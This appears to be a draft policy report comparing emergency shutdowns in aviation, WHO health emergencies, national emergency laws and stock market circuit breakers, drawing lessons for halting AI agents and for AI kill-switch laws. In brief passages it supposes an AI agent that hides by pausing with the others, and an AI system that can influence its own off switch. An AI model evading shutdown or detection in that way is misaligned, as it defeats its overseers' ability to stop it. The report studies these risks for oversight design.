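The mildest tool is a *ground stop*, an order not to take off, which can cover one airport or a whole country. Flights already in the air carry on and land. An *airspace closure* bars aircraft from an area, so any already inside must leave or land. Some flight-planning computers also have an automatic fail-safe that disconnects them when the data look wrong, so that controllers don't act on bad information. Controllers then have to accept fewer flights.

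In an air traffic shutdown, it matters that departures stop first, because each one adds another aircraft that has to land. A company that had to stop thousands of AI agents could likewise block new tasks first, then let each agent finish or undo its current task.

### 11 September 2001

On 11 September 2001, Ben Sliney was on his first day as national operations manager at the command centre of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control. After hijackers flew two airliners into the World Trade Center, the centre stopped departures along most of the East Coast, and Sliney then extended the ground stop to the whole country. At 9:42 a.m. the centre learned from the news that an aircraft had hit the Pentagon, and Sliney ordered every aircraft in the air to land at the nearest airport. The official report, in a passage reproduced by 911plus, calls this "an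 unprecedented order".

AIN's *Shutdown of National Airspace System Was ‘Organized Mayhem’* (2001), a trade magazine account from two weeks after the shutdown, reports that the Department of Transportation closed the airspace at 9:25. The account may have merged the landing order with the earlier ground stop.

It wasn't obvious that Sliney had the authority to make either decision. When he testified to the 9/11 Commission, Senator Slade Gorton suggested that he didn't. Sliney answered that he was responsible for the safe operation of the airspace and believed he could do both. Monte Belger, the FAA's acting deputy head at the time, agreed and pointed out that the command centre ordered smaller ground stops every day. A more cautious manager might have asked headquarters first, but another commissioner, John Lehman, described headquarters that morning as a "black hole".

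A written plan called SCATANA did exist. It dated from 1971 and assumed a military attack from outside the country. According to AIN, officials followed its main procedures without formally invoking it, and nobody had publicly acknowledged a field test of such a plan since 1962. The United States and Canada grounded civil aircraft for 12 hours in 1961, in the largest of the Cold War exercises, but airlines had more than two months' notice. The plan had also begun to take effect once by mistake, in November 1979, when a training scenario entered the live computers of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command.

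The plan seems to have helped more with getting aircraft flying again than with grounding them. *Command Cells Speed Airspace Reactivation* describes how NORAD's commander activated a limited version of the plan after the landing order, which made it easier to get military, police and firefighting aircraft back into the air.

About 4,500 aircraft were flying when Sliney gave the order, and all landed without incident. According to AIN, the last airliner landed in the continental United States at 2:07 p.m., nearly four and a half hours after the order. Most airliners went on to their destinations, which were often the nearest suitable airports. Parking was harder because gates at major airports filled within minutes, and aircraft backed up on the taxiways. The shutdown required space for every aircraft it stopped, and some of that space was in Canada, which took about 120 flights arriving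 from overseas.

Flying resumed in stages:

- On 12 September, airlines could move aircraft and crews without passengers.
- At 11 a.m. on 13 September, the Transportation Secretary, Norman Mineta, reopened the airspace to airlines, but only at airports that met an 11-point security check. Fewer than 100 had passed that morning, and at least 200 had by mid-afternoon.
- By 17 September, private aircraft could fly if they filed a flight plan and flew under air traffic control. Most other private flying was still banned.

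Restrictions were sometimes reimposed after being lifted. Crop dusters resumed flying on 14 September, but the FAA grounded them two days later after warnings that terrorists might use them to spread chemicals. They were flying again on the 18th. Some private operators gave false call signs to get around the rules. A week after the attacks, airlines were running only about 60% of their usual flights, partly because of new security checks. Reagan National Airport in Washington was still closed, with no date for reopening.

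<!-- Editor: the Washington restrictions that became permanent are missing here. The research found no source for them, so this passage still has to be sourced and written. -->

NORAD, the FAA and the TSA later rewrote the plan. Braymen (2007), in *NORAD, FAA, TSA update emergency preparedness plan*, quotes a NORAD officer who called the 2001 response "basically all or nothing". The new plan gives officials a range of options, from special radio procedures to clearing the airspace. The officer also said that restricting an area makes dangerous aircraft easier to spot, because they are probably the ones that don't leave. A similar approach might work with AI agents. If a company told all its agents to pause, it could first investigate the ones that kept running, though an agent trying to avoid detection would pause with the rest.

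Under the *Plan for the Emergency Security Control of Air Traffic (ESCAT)* (eCFR, 2006), military commanders declare and end the emergency mode after consulting the civil agencies. Eight priority levels determine who may still fly, starting with the president and air defence. Each regional control centre must have a plan for landing or diverting all aircraft, which it reviews every year. The command centre confirms an order by calling back over a secure line, a protection against forgery that the AI Kill Switch Act lacks. The plan requires a test at least once a year, but a test may not ground or divert any aircraft, so it mostly checks whether the message gets through. Like the American AI bill, the plan sets no expiry date for restrictions.

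### The American ground stop of January 2023

Before a flight, pilots check official notices about hazards such as closed runways. The system that distributes these notices in the United States failed at 3:28 p.m. Washington time on 10 January 2023 and stopped processing new notices and changes, according to OPSGROUP (2023). The next morning the FAA stopped all domestic departures. It let Newark and Atlanta restart early because traffic was building up there, and lifted the stop everywhere else at 8:50 a.m., The CyberWire reported.

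The halt lasted only about an hour and a half, but AIN (2023) reported that the outage caused thousands of delays and cancellations. The FAA (2023) traced the outage to contractors who unintentionally deleted files while resynchronizing the main database with its backup, so maintenance of the backup damaged the main system.

The FAA saw no sign of danger in the air that morning, but it stopped departures because it had lost a source of safety information. Such a loss can be a good reason to activate an emergency mode. An AI company would face a similar decision if its monitoring failed while its agents kept working. The FAA let flights continue for nearly 16 hours before it stopped departures. That may have been reasonable, since older notices don't all become useless at once and fewer aircraft fly at night. But a company would do better to decide in advance how long its agents may run unmonitored.

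### Britain, 28 August 2023

The most thorough of the four investigations is the *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), from a panel appointed by the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), Britain's aviation regulator. NATS (En Route), or NERL, controls flights over Britain. On a busy public holiday, one valid flight plan disabled both its flight-planning computer and the backup.

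The plan was for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. Flight plans describe a route as a series of waypoints, each with a short code, and some codes refer to more than one place. Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic across Europe, added extra waypoints to the plan, as it routinely does, and sent it to NERL. The failure then went as follows:

1. NERL's computer found where the flight would enter British airspace and began looking for the point where it would leave.
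2. It accepted an exit point only if the same code appeared in the airline's original plan. Eurocontrol had added the first two candidates, so the computer rejected them.
3. The next candidate was Deauville in France, code DVL. Eurocontrol had added that one too, but the original plan contained another DVL, Devil's Lake in North Dakota.
4. The computer treated the two as the same place and concluded that the flight would leave Britain long before it arrived.
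5. It raised a critical error and disconnected itself, as its designers had intended.
6. The backup took over, received the same plan and did the same thing.

All this took about 20 seconds. The backup had its own room, power supply and data feed, which would have helped in a fire or a power cut. But it ran identical software on identical hardware, so it added no protection against this fault.

Controllers still had four hours of stored flight data, which gave NERL time to respond. Staff could enter only about 60 flight plans an hour by hand, while the computer could process about 800 in a busy period, so they concentrated on updating flights already in the air. From 11 a.m. Eurocontrol limited departures so that no more than 360 flights an hour would enter British airspace, and by 1 p.m. the limit was 30. These limits could not restrict aircraft that had already taken off or were leaving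 from airports outside the European region. The panel found no report of a safety incident that resulted directly from the failure.

Recovery was slow, partly because the faulty plan stayed at the front of the queue. The messaging system deleted a plan only once the computer had processed it, so each time engineers reconnected the two, the computer received the same plan and stopped again. The engineer who could do a full restart was on call at home and took an hour and a half to arrive. NERL brought in the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, only after more than four hours. The manufacturer estimated that it then found a solution within 30 minutes.

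| Time on 28 August | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8:32 a.m. | Both computers stop |
| 11:00 a.m. | Limits on departures begin |
| 11:47 a.m. | The on-call engineer reaches the site |
| 12:32 p.m. | The stored flight data run out |
| 12:39 p.m. | NERL's design expert speaks to the manufacturer |
| 2:27 p.m. | Automatic processing resumes |
| 6:03 p.m. | The last limits end |

The disruption continued for days after the restrictions ended because aircraft and crews were in the wrong places. More than 700,000 passengers had flights cancelled or delayed, including about 300,000 whose flights were cancelled, and some did not get home until the following weekend. The panel put the total cost at roughly £75 million to £100 million.

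Having suitably skilled engineers on site at all times would cost £11.5 million to £16.9 million a year, according to NERL. That would pay for itself only if it prevented an incident of this size every four to nine years, and on this occasion it would have saved perhaps an hour and a half. The panel didn't think year-round cover was clearly worth the money, but it saw a case for more cover in busy periods such as the summer. Calling the manufacturer sooner would be cheaper. The equivalent for AI would be deciding beforehand when the staff running a service must call the people who built the model, whatever the hour.

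NERL and the panel disagreed about whether the fail-safe should have stopped everything. NERL argued that disconnecting was the safest choice because the software could not determine whether one plan or many were bad. The panel thought the system should have set the bad plan aside and kept processing the others. Tests in June 2024 strongly supported the panel's view. NERL found that the original 2018 software would have sent this plan to a person and continued processing the rest. Frequentis Comsoft had left out the check needed to do this when it rewrote the software in 2021, and NERL had not known that the check existed.

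An update to an AI model or its monitors could remove a safeguard in the same way, especially one that nobody had written down. Tests after each update would need to cover how the system fails as well as how it normally works. The regulator did not audit the 2021 change because it judged the change unlikely to create a significant safety risk. It was arguably right about safety, but in choosing what to audit it gave little weight to the disruption that a safe failure can cause.

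### El Paso, February 2026

Late on Tuesday 10 February 2026, the FAA ordered a ten-day closure of the airspace around El Paso, Texas, but reopened it the next morning. Boston 25 News (2026) quoted the FAA's announcement that there was "no threat to commercial aviation".

The Trump administration said that drones belonging to Mexican drug cartels had crossed the border and that the FAA and the Pentagon had dealt with them. Unnamed officials, however, told the Associated Press that the closure happened because the Pentagon had let US Customs and Border Protection use an anti-drone laser (The Texas Tribune, 2026). Sources cited by DW said the FAA and the Pentagon had planned to discuss the laser on 20 February, but the Army went ahead without the FAA's approval.

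Accounts also differ on what the laser hit. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, cites a *New York Times* report that the target was a party balloon, while OPB's *US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026) reports that the laser hit nothing. ASIS notes that a ten-day closure would have lasted until just after the planned meeting, which would explain the odd length, but no official has confirmed this explanation.

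Senator Tammy Duckworth, a Democratic critic of the administration, described the dispute in a letter asking three inspectors general to investigate. According to Duckworth (2026), the FAA says it had to close the airspace because the Defense Department did not supply the data needed for a safety assessment. A nominee for a senior Pentagon post told the Senate that coordination had lasted 14 months and that the law did not require the FAA's approval. Duckworth replied that the same law requires the two agencies to assess the risk to the airspace first. FAA administrator Bryan Bedford said in a closed briefing that the operation "was not well coordinated".

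If the FAA's account is right, it closed the airspace because it could not switch off the laser. The closure restricted airlines and passengers who had nothing to do with the danger. Officials who need to stop an AI system may also shut down whatever they control. Under the Lords amendment, for example, a minister would close a whole data centre to stop one unreleased model.

The White House ordered the reopening, according to a *New York Times* report excerpted by ThreatBeat. But the FAA and the Pentagon did not announce a completed safety assessment until 10 April. It found that the laser posed no undue risk to passenger aircraft, according to the FAA (2026). So either the laser was no longer in use when flights resumed, or passengers flew near a weapon whose risks the FAA had not finished assessing. The original closure could still have been reasonable, since in February the FAA apparently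 lacked the data to tell whether the laser was safe.

A second closure followed on 26 February near Fort Hancock, about 50 miles away, after the military used a laser to shoot down a Customs and Border Protection drone. This closure was smaller and did not affect commercial flights.

### Who could start and end each restriction

| Event | Who activated it | On what evidence | Who ended it | How long it lasted |
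|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 | An FAA operations manager | Hijackings, crashes and reports of other suspicious flights | The Transportation Secretary, in stages | About two days for airlines |
| January 2023 | The FAA | Loss of the notice system | The FAA | About an hour and a half |
| August 2023 | A computer, after which NERL and Eurocontrol limited departures | One flight plan that looked impossible | NERL, with the manufacturer's help | Six hours for the computer, seven for the limits |
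| February 2026 | The FAA | Disputed: cartel drones, or a laser it had not assessed | The FAA, reportedly on White House orders | Overnight |

On September 11, 2001, a manager could stop air traffic, but only a cabinet member could restart it. This division makes sense when stopping late is much more dangerous than restarting late. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a cabinet member would make both decisions and would have to consult two other officials before issuing an order, which could take too long in an emergency like September 11. AI companies could reduce this delay by giving their duty engineers clear authority to stop a system without asking an executive, and by promising not to punish them for reasonable mistakes.

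A senior official's approval doesn't by itself make it safe to lift a restriction. When Mineta reopened the airspace, each airport had to pass a security test. The El Paso reopening came from even higher up, but no comparable test has been made public. A president or chief executive facing pressure from angry customers may be the person most tempted to end a restriction early.

### What investigators can find out

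Investigators are good at reconstructing what happened, especially when there are machine records. The British panel could follow the failure minute by minute and explain why the backup did not help. But it had to add to its account of the software two months after finishing its report, because NERL had at first investigated only the version in use on the day of the failure.

Human decisions are harder to trace. At 9:16 a.m. on 11 September, the FAA's Boston centre asked the command centre to warn pilots nationwide about cockpit security. No such warning went out, although the far more drastic airspace shutdown worked that same morning. At 9:28, hijackers took over United Airlines Flight 93. The 9/11 Commission had evidence of which manager received the request, but Sliney and a colleague both testified they had never heard of it.

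Investigators also depend on information that others may withhold. The British panel asked airlines for passenger lists so that it could survey the people affected. The airlines refused, and the regulator had no power to compel them, so the passenger figures are estimates. An investigator of an AI incident would need the company's logs far more than the panel needed the passenger lists. Secrecy can also be an obstacle. According to Duckworth, the administration said that the Texas incidents were classified.

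The larger problem is that nobody appoints a panel when a ground stop for a thunderstorm goes smoothly, so investigations can't show how often emergency modes fail. NERL did report that its system had handled more than 15 million flight plans without meeting this combination of conditions. But the system dates from 2018, so many of those plans presumably went through the software that preceded the 2021 version. That older software would have coped with the faulty flight plan, so the total overstates the 2021 version's record.

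Selection also hides any harm that a restriction prevented. The hijackers had already taken all four aircraft when Sliney ordered everyone to land, and no investigation has established that the order stopped a fifth hijacking. The order was still sensible, because nobody in the command centre could have known there were only four.

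## The record of pandemic declarations and restrictions

Pandemic restrictions can last for years, and officials must repeatedly decide whether to keep them while people disagree about whether the danger has passed. Airspace closures provide little evidence about such long emergency modes because they usually end within days.

### How WHO declares an emergency

The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, can declare a *public health emergency of international concern*. Under the International Health Regulations, which bind 196 states, an event qualifies if it meets three criteria:

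- it is extraordinary;
- it puts other countries' health at risk through the international spread of disease;
- it may require a coordinated international response.

The definition sets no minimum number of cases or deaths, so applying it takes judgement. A country must notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event as a possible emergency. The Director-General then consults the country and an Emergency Committee, a group of outside experts convened for that outbreak. The committee only advises. In July 2022 the mpox committee split nine to six against declaring an emergency, and the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared one anyway.

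A declaration leads to *temporary recommendations*, such as screening travellers at airports, which expire after three months unless the Director-General extends them. Nannini and Burci (2024), in *Standing Recommendations under the International Health Regulations (2005)*, explain that states need not follow the recommendations and that the Regulations provide no way to monitor whether they do. WHO therefore decides when to declare an emergency, while each government chooses its own restrictions.

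The latest declaration, on 17 May 2026, was for Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) applies the criteria one by one. Congo's Ituri province had only eight confirmed cases at that point, along with 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths. But eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, which suggested a much larger outbreak than anyone had detected, and this species of Ebola virus had no approved vaccine. Two travellers had already fallen ill in Uganda's capital, and the affected countries needed help to find out how far the disease had spread.

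According to WHO (2026), Tedros was the first Director-General to declare an emergency before convening the committee. The committee met two days later and agreed. The suspicion of a larger outbreak proved correct. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths in Congo by 17 November. The prompt declaration did not contain the disease, partly because fighting in the region kept health workers from reaching patients.

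### Nine declarations

| Emergency | Outbreak began or came to light | Declared | Ended | Months in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | Early 2009 | April 2009 | August 2010 | 16 |
| Polio | New international spread in 2013 | May 2014 | Latest renewal announced August 2026 | Over 140 |
| Ebola, West Africa | December 2013 | August 2014 | March 2016 | 20 |
| Zika | 2015 | February 2016 | November 2016 | 10 |
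| Ebola, eastern Congo | August 2018 | July 2019 | June 2020 | 11 |
| COVID-19 | December 2019 | January 2020 | May 2023 | 39 |
| Mpox | May 2022 | July 2022 | May 2023 | 10 |
| Mpox, new variant | September 2023 | August 2024 | September 2025 | 13 |
| Ebola, Congo and Uganda | By May 2026 | May 2026 | Renewed November 2026 | Over 6 |

The seven emergencies that have ended lasted a median of 13 months. The wait before a declaration varied widely. For the Ebola outbreak that began in eastern Congo in 2018, it was almost a year, because the committee advised three times against declaring an emergency. In April 2019 the committee said that a declaration would bring "no added benefit", although added benefit is not one of the criteria. When a trigger relies on judgement, the people applying it can add unwritten conditions.

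### A supposed false alarm and a late one

H1N1 influenza had reached only three countries when WHO declared an emergency in April 2009. In June, WHO declared a pandemic under a separate scale, which activated vaccine contracts that several governments had signed in advance. The virus was milder than many had feared, and governments were left with large stocks of unused vaccine. Critics, including the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, accused WHO of exaggerating the danger, and some suspected that drug companies had influenced WHO.

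An independent review committee chaired by Harvey Fineberg, an American public health expert, reported in 2011 that it had found no evidence of wrongdoing, but criticised WHO for keeping the names of the Emergency Committee's members secret and for lacking a good way to measure severity. A later WHO-sponsored study estimated that the virus killed about as many people as seasonal flu does, but caused the loss of more years of life because more of the dead were under 65.

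The H1N1 declaration was not strictly a false activation, because the virus met the written criteria, which do not mention severity. The larger mistake was the vaccine orders, which depended on a label that described how far the virus had spread, although the need for vaccine also depended on how dangerous it was. A hospital could make the same mistake if it automatically disconnected an AI service whenever a government declared an "AI incident".

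In the West African Ebola epidemic, by contrast, WHO was slow to declare an emergency. Laboratories confirmed the virus in Guinea in March 2014, but WHO did not declare an emergency until 8 August, when nearly 1,000 people had died. The epidemic eventually killed more than 11,000. A WHO-commissioned panel chaired by Barbara Stocking, the former head of Oxfam, concluded in 2015 that the delay was unjustifiable. It found that WHO had been reluctant to challenge the affected governments, which worried about trade and travel.

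Nobody knows how many lives an earlier declaration would have saved, and the 2026 outbreak is a reason not to assume it would have saved most of them. The accusations over H1N1 may also have made WHO more cautious in 2014, much as false trips lead plant operators to bypass a safety system. This explanation is plausible but hard to prove, because the governments' objections alone could explain the delay.

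### Polio, an emergency since 2014

WHO declared the spread of polio an emergency on 5 May 2014. *Impediments to Progress Toward Polio Eradication During 2014–2024* reports that the virus had recently travelled long distances, including from Pakistan to Syria and from Nigeria to Somalia. *Achieving the end game* describes the declaration's main purpose as political advocacy for eradication.

Countries where poliovirus circulates are supposed to stop residents from travelling abroad without proof of vaccination. WHO's *Statement of the Twenty-Sixth Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2020) sets out when the recommendations for each country end. A country generally stops counting as infected 13 months after its last case, which allows a year without the virus and a month for laboratory work. It then counts as vulnerable for another year, after which the recommendations normally cease to apply.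 The emergency as a whole has no comparable schedule for ending.

Cases of wild polio fell from 359 in 2014 to 22 in 2017. In a May 2016 statement reproduced in the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *POLIO [to 28 May 2016]* (2016), the committee acknowledged that international spread had become less likely but still recommended continuing the emergency, partly because the world was closer than ever to eradication and the consequences of failure would be so serious. On that reasoning, both rising and falling case numbers can justify an extension.

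Cases then rose to 176 in 2019. Defenders of the long emergency can point out that the danger had not ended when cases fell to 22. But the rise came while the emergency was in force, which is also evidence that the declaration had lost much of its effect.

Under the Regulations, temporary recommendations "may not continue beyond the second World Health Assembly" after the declaration they relate to, according to the text in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024). The Assembly meets every May, so the polio recommendations appear to have been due to end in 2015. They continued past that limit, and the COVID-19 recommendations also outlasted theirs. WHO may regard each renewal as a new determination that restarts the period, but on that reading it could extend recommendations indefinitely.

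The three-month reviews have continued, though not always on time. By May 2026 the committee had met 45 times, about once every 3.3 months. The Kabul Tribune's *WHO Extends Global Polio Emergency as Afghanistan and Pakistan Remain Endemic* reports that the outcome of the 45th meeting came out only on 25 August. As in 2016 and 2020, the committee was unanimous that the emergency should continue.

WHO can instead issue *standing recommendations*, which cover long-term risks and do not require an emergency. It first used them in August 2023 to step down from the COVID-19 and mpox emergencies. Nannini and Burci note that in December 2023 the polio committee acknowledged concerns about the length of the polio emergency and raised the possibility of using standing recommendations to step down from it.

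### The "pandemic emergency"

Amendments to the Regulations that took effect on 19 September 2025 added a higher level of alarm, the *pandemic emergency*. They do not apply to states that rejected them, such as the United States. The Director-General first decides whether an event is an ordinary international emergency and then whether it also meets four further conditions. A communicable disease must:

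- have spread widely within and between several countries, or be at high risk of doing so;
- exceed the capacity of their health systems, or be at high risk of doing so;
- cause substantial social or economic disruption, or be at high risk of doing so;
- require rapid international action that involves all of government and society.

The 2026 Ebola epidemic was the first new outbreak WHO judged under these rules, and Tedros decided it was not a pandemic emergency. WHO rated the risk as high in the region but low for the rest of the world.

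The new level addresses a different problem from the one many governments had complained about. Nannini and Burci describe critics who thought the old system too binary, and several states, including the United States, proposed intermediate alerts. An intermediate alert might have helped in early 2014, when officials were unwilling to declare a full emergency. The amendments instead added a level above the existing one, so the first formal step is as large as before. The new level also adds less to the response than its name suggests, because most duties in the amended text, including WHO's duty to help countries obtain vaccines, apply at both levels.

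The amendments also state that an emergency ends when the event no longer meets the definition, so the test for ending an emergency is the same as the test for declaring one. WHO has some protection against ending an emergency too early, because it can issue new temporary recommendations afterward to prevent a recurrence or detect one quickly.

<!-- Editor: the research for this section covered only WHO. The 2011 and 2015 reviews above, and everything below on Germany, Title 42, the PREP Act, the National Emergencies Act, expiry clauses and Medicaid, were written from general knowledge and still need sources. -->

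### Germany's emergency brake

Germany adopted a much more precise rule in April 2021. Its federal "emergency brake" applied separately to each district, based on the number of new COVID-19 cases per 100,000 residents over the previous seven days. If that figure was above 100 for three days in a row, restrictions began two days later. They ended two days after the figure had been below 100 for five working days in a row. The whole scheme expired on 30 June.

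If a district was above 100 on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, restrictions began on Friday. The count towards lifting them could start on Saturday, which German law treats as a working day. If the figure stayed below 100 on Saturday and from Monday to Thursday, the restrictions ended the following Saturday, after eight days. Any working day at 100 or above restarted the count.

The thresholds for entering and leaving the mode were the same number, so the protection against repeated switching came from the waiting times, which were three days above the threshold to enter and five days below it to leave. If each day's figure were an independent coin toss, three days in a row above the threshold would have a one in eight chance, and five in a row below it a one in 32 chance. Consecutive seven-day totals share six days of data, so the real figures were not independent, but the rule still made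 the mode harder to leave than to enter.

Restrictions increased in three steps. Above 100, districts had a night curfew and strict limits on private meetings, leisure venues closed, and schools taught pupils in alternating groups. Above 150, most non-essential shops could no longer receive customers by appointment. Above 165, schools had to stop teaching most pupils in person.

The national figure peaked at about 170 in late April, within days of the brake taking effect, and was down to about 5 when the scheme expired. The decline began too soon for the brake to have started it, because people usually test positive a week or more after they catch the virus. Statisticians at LMU Munich reported in May 2021 that they saw no direct link between the brake and the rate of transmission. Vaccination was also speeding up, the weather was getting warmer, and the German states had already agreed on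 a similar brake in March.

The brake may still have made the decline faster. Comparing districts just above 100 with districts just below it is an imperfect way to find out. Some districts crossed the line because of a single outbreak in a factory or care home, and their figures would have dropped afterwards under any policy. Many districts below the line had strict state rules anyway. A government-appointed expert committee concluded in 2022 that Germany had collected too little data to judge many of its pandemic measures properly. Germany's constitutional court upheld the curfew and contact limits in November 2021, but it was deciding whether parliament could reasonably have expected them to work, which is a weaker test than whether they did work.

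The rule for lifting restrictions worked well. Residents could look up the figure it relied on, calculate the earliest date restrictions could end and check whether officials followed the rule. A government that wanted the same for an AI emergency mode would have to plan the evaluation before first activating the mode, for example by deciding which data companies must keep.

### American measures that outlasted their reason

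Title 42 of the United States Code allows health officials to bar entry to people who might bring in a communicable disease. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used this power in March 2020 to let border agents expel migrants without hearing their asylum claims. The first order lasted 30 days. Officials extended it, then made it open-ended with regular reviews. Agents carried out nearly 3 million expulsions, many of them involving people who tried to enter more than once.

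In April 2022 the CDC announced that the order was no longer necessary and would end in May. A federal judge in Louisiana blocked the decision because the agency had not first asked the public for comments. The CDC had issued the order itself without seeking comments, citing the emergency. Another judge struck the order down in November, but the Supreme Court kept it in place at the request of states that feared a rise in migration. Justice Neil Gorsuch objected that "the current border crisis is not a COVID crisis". The order ended in May 2023 because its text tied it to the federal public health emergency, which expired that month.

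Title 42 is a clear case of a restriction lasting too long, because the agency that imposed it was unable to end it. The restriction had gained a second use, and people who valued that use went to court to keep it in place. It was also legally easier to impose than to lift. A law on AI shutdowns could avoid that problem by stating that the official who issued an order may withdraw it without further procedure once the return conditions are met.

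The PREP Act is a more debatable case. This 2005 law lets the US health secretary protect companies and health workers from most lawsuits over vaccines, drugs and tests used against a health threat. It restrains patients who believe that a product injured them. They can apply to a federal fund, which has paid few COVID-19 claims. In December 2024 the health department extended the act's COVID-19 declaration to the end of 2029, more than six years after the public health emergency ended.

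Critics say an emergency measure is turning into ordinary law. Supporters reply that pharmacists in many states needed the declaration to give COVID-19 vaccines, and that manufacturers might hesitate to respond to the next threat if protection ended quickly. The Act also allows a declaration based only on a credible risk of a future emergency, so the extension may well be lawful. But a condition that loose could justify protection for almost any length of time.

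Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 to stop presidents from leaving emergencies in force indefinitely. An emergency under the Act lapses after a year unless the president issues a brief notice renewing it. President Carter declared one over Iran in November 1979, and his successors have kept renewing it. More than 40 national emergencies were in force in 2025, most of them supporting economic sanctions.

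The National Emergencies Act originally let Congress end an emergency by a vote of both houses. After a Supreme Court ruling in 1983 made such votes ineffective, Congress amended the Act so that a resolution needs either the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house to override a veto. Congress voted twice in 2019 to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, and he vetoed both resolutions. Congress is also supposed to consider every six months whether each emergency should continue, but for decades it mostly ignored this duty.

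### Whether expiry clauses shorten emergencies

The Iranian emergency has been due to expire every year for more than four decades and has been renewed each time. Adding an expiry date to the AI Kill Switch Act, which has none, would therefore achieve little if the Secretary could renew an order alone.

Requiring a legislature to approve each renewal is stricter, but results vary. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015, and parliament renewed it six times. It ended two years later, after parliament had written several of the emergency powers into ordinary law. After the attacks of September 2001, Canada gave police powers of preventive arrest with a five-year limit. Parliament let those powers lapse in 2007, after police had hardly used them, and brought them back in 2013.

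*The Bound Executive* (Ginsburg and Versteeg, 2021) surveyed pandemic responses around the world and found that courts, legislatures and regional governments often constrained national leaders. It does not isolate the effect of expiry clauses, which would be difficult to do. Countries that write strict expiry clauses also tend to have strong parliaments and courts, which might have ended the emergency anyway. An expiry clause may even lengthen some emergencies by making legislators more willing to grant broad powers.

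These examples suggest that an expiry date matters most when renewal must be approved by someone who can refuse and has a reason to look at the evidence. It also helps if the restriction ends when nobody acts. Germany's brake had both features, since keeping it after June would have required a new vote in parliament. But infections were so low by then that this was an easy test of the expiry clause.

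### The case for lifting slowly

Emergency powers can also expire at a bad time. In 2020, Germany's parliament declared a national epidemic situation, which gave the government special powers and later had to be renewed every three months. It lapsed on 25 November 2021, when the national seven-day figure was above 400, more than twice its peak around the time of the emergency brake. Parliament had passed narrower powers to replace it, but the states soon needed stricter measures again, and parliament had to amend the law within weeks.

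Lifting a restriction too early can mean imposing it again, and people may be less willing to comply the second time. Modelling by Ferguson and colleagues also supported waiting for a lower case count before lifting restrictions.

People also come to depend on emergency measures. During the COVID-19 emergency, Congress paid American states extra to keep almost all existing enrollees on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. It later separated the end date for this measure from the end of the emergency so that states could prepare, but more than 20 million people still lost Medicaid coverage after eligibility checks resumed.

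Critics of lifting restrictions slowly answer that long emergencies also do damage. Lührmann and Rooney's *Autocratization by Decree* (2021) studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that democratic decline was 75% more likely during a state of emergency. Some of that may be because leaders who already want more power are quicker to declare emergencies. A simpler problem is that an official who would be blamed for a new outbreak, but not for keeping a restriction too long, can always safely say "not yet."

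Much of this disagreement disappears if the parts of an emergency mode can end at different times. When WHO ended the COVID-19 emergency, it kept asking countries to report deaths and share genetic data on the virus. An AI company returning a model to service could similarly restore its ordinary uses first and keep the extra monitoring longer. Monitoring is a small burden on users, and it would provide evidence about the model that nobody could collect while it was switched off.

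## Cases where the restrained party could influence the trigger

Stock traders, power companies and a carmaker have been able to change the measurements used to regulate them, and an airline pilot controlled the lock that kept his captain out. These are the closest precedents for an AI system that can affect its own off switch. People living under pandemic restrictions could vote, lobby and sue, but hardly any could change the case counts that officials relied on.

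### Stock market halts and the rush to beat them

A *circuit breaker* halts share trading across a whole market when a stock index falls by a set percentage in a day. American exchanges adopted the first one in 1988, a year after a crash in which prices fell by more than a fifth in a day. The halt is meant to give traders time to take in the news instead of selling in a panic. But the traders it restrains also influence when it starts, because their orders set the prices that trigger it.

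China introduced its stock market circuit breaker in January 2016. A 5% fall in an index of 300 large companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index reached both thresholds. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) reports that it reached the second only seven minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January the index reached both thresholds again, faster, and the whole trading session lasted half an hour. The regulator suspended the rule that day. Its spokesman, quoted in Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016), denied that the rule was the main cause of the slump but admitted that it had done more harm than good.

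Many people blamed the *magnet effect*. A trader who plans to sell this afternoon and sees the index down 4.5% has a reason to sell at once, because selling may be impossible in a few minutes. That sale pushes the index closer to the 5% trigger, which gives other traders the same reason to sell, even if none of them wants a halt. *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Subrahmanyam, 1994) had already shown in theory that halts could increase price swings by making traders bring their trades forward.

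The United States had a similar experience on 27 October 1997, when its circuit breaker activated for the first time. Trading stopped for half an hour after prices fell 4.5%. Prices kept falling when trading resumed, and 24 minutes later they reached a second threshold that closed the market for the day. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which American exchanges wrote with advice from trading firms, describes the common view at the time that the thresholds were too low and too close together, and that the prospect of closure may have added to the selling. The exchanges raised the thresholds to 10%, 20% and 30% the next year, but China's rule had the same faults 18 years later.

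### How a halt can lower prices before it starts

Chen, Petukhov and Wang's model has two groups of investors who disagree about how fast a company will grow. Without a circuit breaker, the share price is an average of what each group thinks the share is worth, weighted by the group's wealth. If optimists own 90% of the wealth and value the share at $100, while pessimists own the rest and value it at $90, the price will be about $99.

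The optimists hold some of their shares with borrowed money, a risk they can tolerate only while they can sell if the price drops. They can't sell during a halt, so they have to repay their debts before it begins. The pessimists are then the buyers who set the price, and they will pay only $90, however small their share of the wealth. The optimists expect this and start selling early, which lowers the price while it is still above the threshold.

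Chen and colleagues define the magnet effect as the increase in the chance that the price reaches the threshold within a given time, compared with the same market without a circuit breaker. The increase is negligible when the price is far from the threshold and generally grows as the price approaches it. It disappears when the price is very close, because the price would almost certainly have reached the threshold anyway.

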